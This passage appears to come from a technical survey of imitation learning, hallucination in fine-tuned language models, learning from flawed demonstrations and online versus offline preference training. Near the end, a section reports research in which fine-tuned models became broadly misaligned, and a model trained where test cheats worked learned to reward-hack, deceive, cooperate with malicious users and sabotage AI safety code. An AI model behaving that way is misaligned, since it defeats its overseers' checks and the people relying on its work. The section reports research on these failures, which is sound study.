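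To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They ran it in the environment with different subsets switched off and used linear regression to estimate which inputs were associated with high total reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to find the true causes. Asking the expert about states where different subsets led to different actions also helped on these two tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed on the Atari games. The researchers had planted the cue in all of these tests.

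Letting a policy practice in the environment without a reward gives mixed results. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a practicing policy to produce runs that resemble the expert's. It overcame the confusion on the hopping task after about 1,500 runs, but it never did better than chance in the Atari games. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) also reports that GAIL failed when the inputs included a misleading variable.

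A reward can correct causal confusion only if the cue and the cause sometimes occur separately during practice. With the brake light, this happens automatically, because once the learner is driving, the light stays off until the learner brakes. A policy that waits for the light therefore crashes and loses reward. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup always stands next to a bowl. If the bowl is also next to the cup in every practice run, a policy that finds the cup by looking for the bowl earns full reward, so the reward does not correct it.

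The reward model can also rely on the wrong cue. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which rewards learned from human preferences showed causal confusion even with many comparisons.

Another remedy is to have people state their reasons. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) had 34 people teach a simulated racing car. Some could add instructions such as "slow down before turns", which a language model turned into a policy restricted to the relevant inputs. These policies were more robust than an ordinary network trained on demonstrations alone. The language model also added driving knowledge that the users had not supplied, so their reasons may not account for the whole gain.

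### Acting on knowledge the learner lacks

Both of the imagined drivers could see the pedestrian, but in other tasks the expert has information that the learner never receives. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. An imitator without this knowledge can only pick a box at random. But the opened box always contained the prize in the demonstrations, so a model trained on them will open either box and predict with certainty that the prize is inside. It treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

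Such delusions can stop an imitator from learning by experience. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator starts out not knowing which is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20% to 8%. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. In one sample run, the imitator played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20.

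More demonstrations don't help, because someone who knew the answer chose the plays in all of them. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of plays would mislead the imitator. Ortega and colleagues propose that the expert label each step of the learner's own run with the action the expert would have taken, much as in DAgger. Rewarding the learner for its winnings should also work if it practises on many sets of machines, since sticking with a losing machine earns less. The problem is small when the learner's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

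Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, applied similar reasoning to language models. A person who knows a fact doesn't ask about it, so a model that copies this person won't ask either, even when it lacks the fact. It guesses instead and acts as confidently as the person would. Conversely, a model that is better at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use a calculator too often.

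John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the mismatch to explain why chatbots make things up, in a 2023 lecture that The Decoder reported. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out the argument in more detail. It has five steps:

1. Pretraining gives the model some facts and not others.
2. The people who write answers for fine-tuning can't tell which facts the model has. Schulman's example is a question about the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo".
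3. SFT makes the written answer more probable in either case.
4. If the model has the fact, it learns a habit of stating facts that it has. If it doesn't, the habit that carries over to other questions is to state something plausible.
5. So correct answers can train a model to make things up.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Answers it makes up are mostly wrong and score badly, so it should learn to answer when it has the fact and abstain otherwise. Schulman thought that cloning can teach a model how to express doubt, but that reinforcement learning is needed to teach it when to do so.

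Step 4 is the least certain. Goldberg accepts that the model might simply memorise the new answer, which would do no harm. One reader of the essay objected that in the InstructGPT results, SFT models made things up less often than RLHF models. But those results covered tasks where the prompt supplied the facts, while Schulman's argument is about facts the model has to recall.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

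Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sampled 170 answers to each of many short factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the facts were unknown, stopping early gave 43.0% accuracy on test questions, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned all the examples, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Accuracy fell most when every training fact was unknown. In that case, accuracy on facts the original model had reliably recalled fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between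 early stopping and the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data.

These results support the warning about new facts, but they only partly support step 4, which predicts invented answers about facts the model lacks. The largest losses here were on facts the model had. A different mechanism may be responsible. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that a model which has learned new facts becomes more likely to produce the answers it learned in unrelated contexts.

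Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested step 4 more directly with Llama 2 7B. They expected the model to answer any unfamiliar question with the guess that best fitted the unfamiliar training examples as a group. In one multiple-choice dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C. In a trivia task, they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model learned to say this mainly when a test question was unfamiliar. When they gave the same number of these labels to questions chosen regardless of familiarity, the model said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

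Supervised learning can therefore teach a model when to abstain, which Schulman thought needed reinforcement learning. Someone must first find out which questions that particular model can answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues relabelled their unknown facts in the same way. The model then answered 59% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy no longer fell with more training.

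Some invented facts come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors can be unavoidable for a model even if its pretraining text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model whose probabilities match the text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Rewards that teach guessing

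A model trained with reinforcement learning learns to abstain only if abstaining sometimes scores higher than guessing. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a model that is right with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $5p-3$ for answering. When "I don't know" also scored −3, answering was never worse than abstaining, and the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, answering was better only if $p$ was above 0.6, and the model learned to abstain.

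Most tests of language models use a simpler rule that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

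In Gekhman and colleagues' results, which model does better depends on the scoring rule. With early stopping, the ordinary model got 43% of questions right and 57% wrong, while the model trained to abstain got about 36% right and 22% wrong. The ordinary model has higher accuracy, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −14 per hundred questions and the abstaining model scores +14.

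Kalai and colleagues' argument is about the incentives that tests create. Developers can train with a different reward from the one the tests use, but a model that abstains more will score lower on most leaderboards.

In RLHF the reward comes from comparisons, which may rank the answers correctly and still set the wrong threshold. Let $r_c$, $r_w$ and $r_0$ be the scores of a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Ignoring the KL penalty, answering pays when

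$$p > \frac{r_0-r_w}{r_c-r_w}$$

Suppose judges prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, these preferences correspond to reward differences of about 3 and 1, so the policy maximizes expected reward by answering whenever it is more than 25% confident. That threshold depends on how consistently the judges agreed, not on how much harm a wrong answer does in use.

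The reward model can also lack the facts it needs to judge an answer. Kang and colleagues trained reward models on data in which all the unfamiliar examples were correct, and the models then gave unfamiliar answers high scores whether or not they were true. Reward models trained to avoid these overestimates led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

### Copying a stronger model

Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make things up more often, because those answers contain facts the small models lack. In 2023 many developers were training models this way. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. In more targeted tests, the imitators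 had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the data did not cover heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. This is less surprising given that every example shows the style, while any given fact may appear only once.

Later work showed that imitation can transfer some abilities. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 samples, many of which included R1's written reasoning. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base model reached 47.0%. Written reasoning breaks a hard problem into steps that the smaller model may be able to take, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

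A reward for correct answers gives no credit for style alone, but it can only reinforce solutions that the student sometimes finds. A student that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost never receive the reward. The reward also has to reflect the difference in ability, and the crowd workers' ratings of the ChatGPT imitators largely did not.

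## Learning from flawed demonstrations

The guarantees for behaviour cloning compare the learner with the demonstrator, so they treat the demonstrator's mistakes as correct behaviour. The remedy depends on the kind of mistake. Demonstrators may slip at random, or all hold the same wrong belief. A dataset may also mix skilled demonstrators with unskilled ones, often without recording which were which.

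### Copying people who are right 70% of the time

Suppose a policy has learned to choose each action with the same probability as a crowd of demonstrators in every state. The demonstrators choose correctly 70% of the time on average. If the policy samples its actions from these probabilities, it will also be right 70% of the time, whatever the pattern of mistakes. If it always takes the most common action instead, its accuracy depends heavily on that pattern.

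| Pattern of mistakes | Sampling | Most common action |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips: everyone has a 30% chance of error in every state | 70% | 100% |
| Shared bias: everyone is wrong in the same 30% of states | 70% | 70% |
| Mixed skill: 40% are always right, and the other 60% make the same mistake in half of the states | 70% | 50% |

In the last row, the unskilled majority outvotes the experts wherever the two groups disagree. If the unskilled people's mistakes were split evenly between two wrong actions, each would get 30% of the votes and the right action would get 40%, so the policy would be right everywhere. More data from the same people would not change any of these results.

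Lowering a language model's *temperature*, $\tau$, gradually shifts it from sampling actions to always choosing the most common one. The usual procedure raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 70% and 30% for two actions become 84% and 16% at a temperature of 0.5, and 97% and 3% at 0.25.

### Playing better chess than the teachers

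In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model transcends its demonstrators when it imitates a group of them and outperforms them all. They prove that plain sampling can't achieve this if each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the action in any given state, because the model's expected reward is then the average of the demonstrators' rewards. Sampling at a low enough temperature achieves it if and only if always taking the demonstrators' most common action in each state would beat the best demonstrator.

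An experiment tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next move from the text of a game, without seeing a board or being told the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two both played at a rating of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players whose games it trained on.

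The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a blunder that other players would not have made. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. The moves in their data became less varied as the rating limit rose. This evidence is limited because it comes from three models and from positions common enough to count, which excludes most of the middle game. They also stress that removing errors is different from finding a solution that no human expert could have devised.

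An imitator can learn the right action even when most demonstrations are wrong, as long as no single wrong action is more common than the right one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The experts' false answers were spread over many names, so the true answer was usually the most common one.

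A model can also beat its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, so each averages 70% across the two fields. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the doctor writes 90% of the text about medicine, a model that samples from this text is right 86% of the time in both fields. The theorem about sampling doesn't apply here because the question affects who supplies the answer.

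### Demonstrations with recorded rewards

If the dataset records how well each run went, engineers can clone only the best runs. This helps when demonstrators vary in skill, but it discards data, including the good parts of bad runs.

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses all of the runs. It takes a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, and estimates the total reward that will follow each action. It can therefore join the good first half of one run to the good second half of another. The estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the data, so *conservative* versions subtract a penalty from those estimates.

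Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches mathematically. Their comparison depends on how well the data covers the behaviour of the best possible policy, $\pi^*$. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that $\pi^*$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data with that state and action. The coefficient $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

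$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^* \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

If the data comes from the best policy itself, $C^*$ is 1. If the best policy spends 2% of its time on an action that makes up 0.5% of the data, $C^*$ is at least 4. With $|S|$ states, an effective horizon of $H$ and $N$ recorded steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for cloning and for conservative offline reinforcement learning are

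$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_{BC}) \;\lesssim\; \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}$$

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_{RL}) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

More data shrinks every term except $(C^*-1)H/2$, which accounts for the demonstrators' shortfall. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrators would have that shortfall. If $H=100$ and there is enough data to make $|S|H/N$ equal to 0.01, the bound with perfect demonstrations is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for reinforcement learning, so cloning has the better guarantee. If $C^*$ is 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.51, while the bound for reinforcement learning barely changes.

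The results assume that the data includes rewards, that the total reward of any run is at most 1, and that $C^*$ is finite, which requires the data to include every action that the best policy takes. The bounds are also only upper limits on the loss. At a horizon of 100, the cloning bound reaches the largest possible loss when $C^*$ is 1.02, and above that value it gives no information about how badly cloning will do.

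Kumar and colleagues also proved that, on long tasks, offline reinforcement learning with noisy data can have a better performance guarantee than cloning with the same amount of expert data. The noisy data must still cover the states and actions that matter to the best policy. When an expert sometimes wanders off course, the data show what happens there and how to get back, as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did. The learner can use the recorded rewards to work out which of these detours to avoid.

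The experiments tested the idea on simulated robot tasks. The expert was a hand-written program, and the noisy data included its failed attempts when its actions were disturbed. The offline method was conservative Q-learning (CQL). The table gives success rates for datasets of equal size.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33% | 52% | 92% |
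| Close, open, grasp | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15% | 24% | 86% |

Most of the gain came from the noise rather than the change of algorithm. On seven Atari games, CQL trained on noisy data also did better than cloning the expert.

### Why cloning did better on human data

A year earlier, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion using human demonstrations. Six people of varying skill remotely controlled simulated robot arms, each recording 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, the researchers generated data for two tasks from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. They tested CQL and another offline method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), against plain cloning and a version of cloning with memory of earlier observations.

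| Data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, machine data | 65% | 71% | 91% | 64% |
| Moving a can, machine data | 65% | 69% | 75% | 1% |
| Moving a can, six people | 86% | 100% | 63% | 22% |
| Fitting a nut on a rod, six people | 53% | 78% | 14% | 1% |
| Passing a hammer between arms, six people | 11% | 65% | 3% | 0% |

The two studies agree in part, since an offline reinforcement learning method did best on the machine data here too. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to tuning. In their experiments, untuned CQL usually did no better than cloning, but it improved a lot once they adjusted it for overfitting or underfitting. Tuning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. On their four tasks with human experts, tuned CQL did better than cloning on one, slightly better on another and worse on a third, and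 both methods failed completely on the fourth. Their large gains from noise came with data generated by programs and trained agents.

Human data may be harder for these methods because people act on more than the current state. An operator remembers what they just tried, and a value estimate based only on the current state can't take that into account. This would explain why memory helped cloning so much, but it can't be the full explanation, because cloning without memory still beat both offline methods on the human data.

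The rewards may also have carried little information. Less skilled operators mainly took longer, and a reward for finishing barely distinguishes a slow success from a quick one. Mandlekar and colleagues ran a test in which the reward should have been enough. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, in which they tossed the can out of the bin. Plain cloning, which can't distinguish the two, succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 45% for BCQ and 6% for CQL. In 2021, the standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms often fell short on human demonstrations of what theory shows is possible with the right data.

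The study also shows that filtering can discard useful data. On the nut task, adding demonstrations from the two worst operators to those from the two best raised the success rate of cloning with memory from 66% to 73%, although it lowered plain cloning's success rate from 59% to 47%.

### Rankings in place of rewards

Human demonstrations rarely come with rewards, but people can often say which of two runs was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed that this can be enough to surpass every demonstration. Their method, T-REX, has two steps:

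1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best, and train a network that gives each state a reward, so that the total is higher for better runs. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to thousands of pairs of short clips.
2. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning on this reward.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, which limits the learner to the demonstrator's level of performance. T-REX instead learns a reward function from what distinguishes the better demonstrations from the worse ones. If a simulated robot got further in each better demonstration, the reward network can learn to reward distance, and a policy trained on that reward can then go further than any demonstration.

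Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 points and T-REX averaged 221. These figures are for the best of three training runs. With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX significantly outperformed the best one in three of five games. It also tolerated a moderate share of wrong rankings.

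However, the extrapolation can fail. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored zero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long, close games. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the policy happened to find that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, and it scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration.

Ranking also works poorly on some datasets. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which a ranking-based method infers a reward function that is wrong by a fixed amount, even though some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal. Two demonstrators who are equally good at different parts of a task can't be ranked at all. Kim and colleagues instead set an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing, and keep only the reward functions consistent with every limit. Adding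 demonstrators can then only narrow the set. But someone has to know the limits, and a limit set too low would rule out the true reward function.

A ranking doesn't identify which part of a run was bad. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026), an evaluator watched replays of flawed demonstrations and marked individual moments as good or bad. During cloning, an extra loss term penalised the policy for giving probability to actions marked bad, or to the alternatives to actions marked good. This reduced rule violations by up to 98% across several imitation methods. On the simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks, though, the feedback came from a program that flagged the same violations the evaluation counted. Such feedback is more reliable than most human feedback.

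*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the marks with short descriptions of the progress so far, whether the action was good and how to correct it. A language model was trained to predict these descriptions from both expert and flawed runs. The policy then learned from the expert runs, with a penalty when its action made the expert's description less likely. This method outperformed earlier imitation and offline reinforcement learning methods on eight control tasks. The descriptions came from rules hand-written for each task, using quantities such as the distance to an object, so some of the gain probably comes from the knowledge in those rules.

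### Labels from a weaker model

All of these methods need information about which demonstrations are better, and a capable learner may already have some of it. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) fine-tuned strong language models on answers from much weaker ones and tested whether the strong models also learned the weak models' mistakes. The tasks included 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, so training on them was behaviour cloning with a horizon of one.

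They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$PGR = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks when a GPT-2-level model taught it. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the strong model already knowing how to do the task, so that the labels only have to indicate which task it is.

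An additional term in the loss raised the figure to nearly 80%. With $f$ for the student's predictions, $f_w$ for the teacher's labels, $\hat f$ for the student's own predictions rounded to a definite yes or no, and CE for the cross-entropy loss, the new loss was

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,CE(f, f_w) + \alpha\,CE(f, \hat f)$$

The second part encourages the student to keep its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher. This helps only if the student is usually right then.

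*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a related result for predicting numbers. Under its assumptions, the student's squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the squared disagreement between them. If the teacher's squared error is 0.10 and the squared disagreement is 0.04, the student's squared error is at most 0.06. The main assumption is that the student can represent the truth but can't fit all of the teacher's mistakes. A student flexible enough to copy every label would never disagree with the teacher, so it would have no guaranteed gain. For the same reason, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training the student for too long.

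The results were worst for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than their human judges. Their experiments may have been easier than the real problem. The strong models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman work. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make them easier to copy than a small language model's mistakes.

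### Bad examples with effects beyond the task

A strong model's ability to generalise from flawed examples can also do harm. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

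The insecure code was not enough on its own to cause the misaligned answers. In a second dataset, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. A model trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers. A plausible interpretation is that the first dataset made the model more likely to act like a malicious assistant, and that this carried over to other questions.

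The number and share of bad examples both matter. Betley and colleagues found much less misalignment when they used 500 distinct examples instead of 6,000, with the amount of training held fixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers in several fields, such as health and car maintenance. Broad misalignment appeared once between 25% and 75% of the data was incorrect, depending on the field. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment. A small proportion of honest mistakes in a large dataset is therefore unlikely to cause broad misalignment, though these experiments don't establish a safe level.

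Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers in a narrow field, and it became misaligned more broadly. The effect was stronger in a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

A flawed reward can make a model misbehave more broadly, even if nobody designed it to be malicious. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting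 prevented most of this other misbehavior, although the model still cheated. Similarly, training on insecure code did little harm when the user had asked for the code for a security class.

Developers can inspect the bad examples before training starts in imitation learning, but in reinforcement learning the model produces them during training, so developers have to look for them then too.

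## When judging is easier than doing

An analyst who writes mediocre summaries may still be good at choosing the better of two. Cloning the analyst produces a mediocre summariser, but a reward model trained on the analyst's choices could guide a policy to summaries that the analyst could not have written. This is the main argument for RLHF over imitation, and it depends on a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

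### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a number. A model $f$ writes many answers to each question, and a judge $g$, which may be the same model, scores them. With $J$ for average true quality,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f \text{ after filtering by } g) - J(f)$$

On small Sudoku puzzles, a model with 72 billion parameters was right 8.8% of the time, and keeping only the answers it approved raised this by 17 percentage points. On trivia questions, the same model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than 0.3 points. The model can check a Sudoku grid just by looking for repeated digits, but to check a trivia answer it needs the same fact it would need to answer the question.

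The gap between judging and doing depends on the judge as well as the task. Models of 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing on Sudoku, even though its rules are simple. In mathematics, the gap grew when a more capable model did the judging. It shrank when a more capable model wrote the answers, probably because that model's mistakes were harder to spot.

Models can also be better at judging answers than producing them on factual questions. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it, and in most cases the gap closed with further training. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because recall faded faster than recognition. The trivia test may not have shown this gap because filtering helps only if the model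 sometimes produces the right answer. Models can also be worse at judging than answering. When the researchers changed the answer to a question, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

### Early results with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues asked contractors to compare their models' summaries with human-written ones. The contractors preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. Both models wrote at temperature zero, so the SFT model already had the benefit of choosing the most common action.

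The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their success. After a correction for length, the contractors still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the SFT model of the same size.

The demonstrators and the judges were also different people. The Reddit users summarised their own posts for other readers, while the contractors had detailed instructions and regular feedback from the researchers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judges being more careful, rather than from judging being easier than writing.

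In the InstructGPT experiments, one team of contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some examples. These figures, like the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's win over the full-sized GPT-3, combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT beat the SFT model about 73% of the time, which is more informative about imitation. Even so, InstructGPT had learned from rankings that the SFT model never used, so a fairer test would give both methods the same human data.

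### The same comparisons, used in two ways

Preference training allows such a test. *Offline* methods such as DPO train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. *Online* methods train a reward model on those comparisons, then use it to score new answers from the policy.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four datasets of summaries and chatbot answers. A model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and the policies had 770 million parameters. Both methods used the same loss, so only the source of the answers differed. Online training generally did better at a given KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

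Tang and colleagues concluded that online training does better because its answers come from the current policy as it changes. To test whether a wider range of answers could explain the advantage, they saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little except on one dataset. Training offline on answers from the finished online policy didn't help either, even though these were much better than the original answers. The offline policies also became better than the online ones at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in the dataset, but they wrote worse answers.

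### Why this is puzzling

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues explain why the advantage of online training is surprising. Everything the reward model has learned about people's preferences came from the comparisons. The policy's new answers add no human judgements, because the reward model labels them. Processing data can lose information but can't add any, by a standard result called the data-processing inequality.

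They also proved that, in an idealised case, both routes lead to the same policy. Any policy defines a reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, namely the log-probability of that answer, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x)$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The reward models and the policies come from the same function class, so the possible rewards are exactly the functions $r_\pi$ for policies $\pi$ in $\Pi$.
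2. Optimisation is exact: each stage of training finds the single best solution in its class.
3. There is no reference policy. In place of the KL penalty, the policy earns a bonus equal to its entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, which measures how varied its answers are.

Let $\hat r$ be the reward model that makes the recorded comparisons most likely under the Bradley-Terry model, and $\hat\pi_{MLE}$ the policy whose own reward $r_\pi$ does so. Then

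$$\hat\pi_{RLHF} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) = \hat\pi_{MLE}$$

The proof is short. Both searches minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they find the same one, and $\hat r = \log\hat\pi_{MLE}$. Substituting this into the reinforcement learning objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi_{MLE}(y\mid x)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -KL(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_{MLE})$$

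which is highest when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi_{MLE}$. For example, suppose that only two summaries are possible and judges prefer A 73% of the time. Direct training gives A a probability of 73%. A reward model gives A a lead of one point, and reinforcement learning turns that lead back into a probability of 73%.

A similar theorem covers DPO and RLHF with a reference policy, if the policy class also contains the ideal solutions.

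### Testing the explanations

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the theorem's conditions using the Reddit comparisons and Pythia language models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same comparisons. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model was used to pick the best and the worst, and the policy was trained on that pair with DPO. Offline training also used DPO, with the same settings.

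Online training still did better, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. A second pass of offline training didn't close the gap. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. The table summarises the findings on five possible explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test or argument | Finding |
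|---|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model supplies their labels | The samples add no information about preferences |
| Offline training doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference | Use the same form of penalty in both methods | Online training still did better |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the online training set by adding posts | Almost no further gain |
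| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between the SFT model's own summaries | Online training still improved the offline DPO policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Measure accuracy on familiar kinds of answer too | Reward models were already more accurate there |

These findings don't rule out Tang and colleagues' explanation, because samples that add no information could still make training more effective. When all the comparisons were between the SFT model's own summaries, online training that started from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO. This is what one would expect if the source of the answers matters, because the offline data came from the model that training started from. Tang and colleagues had also found that such data improved offline training. Online training regained its advantage only when it started from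 the offline DPO policy.

### How a simple reward narrows the search

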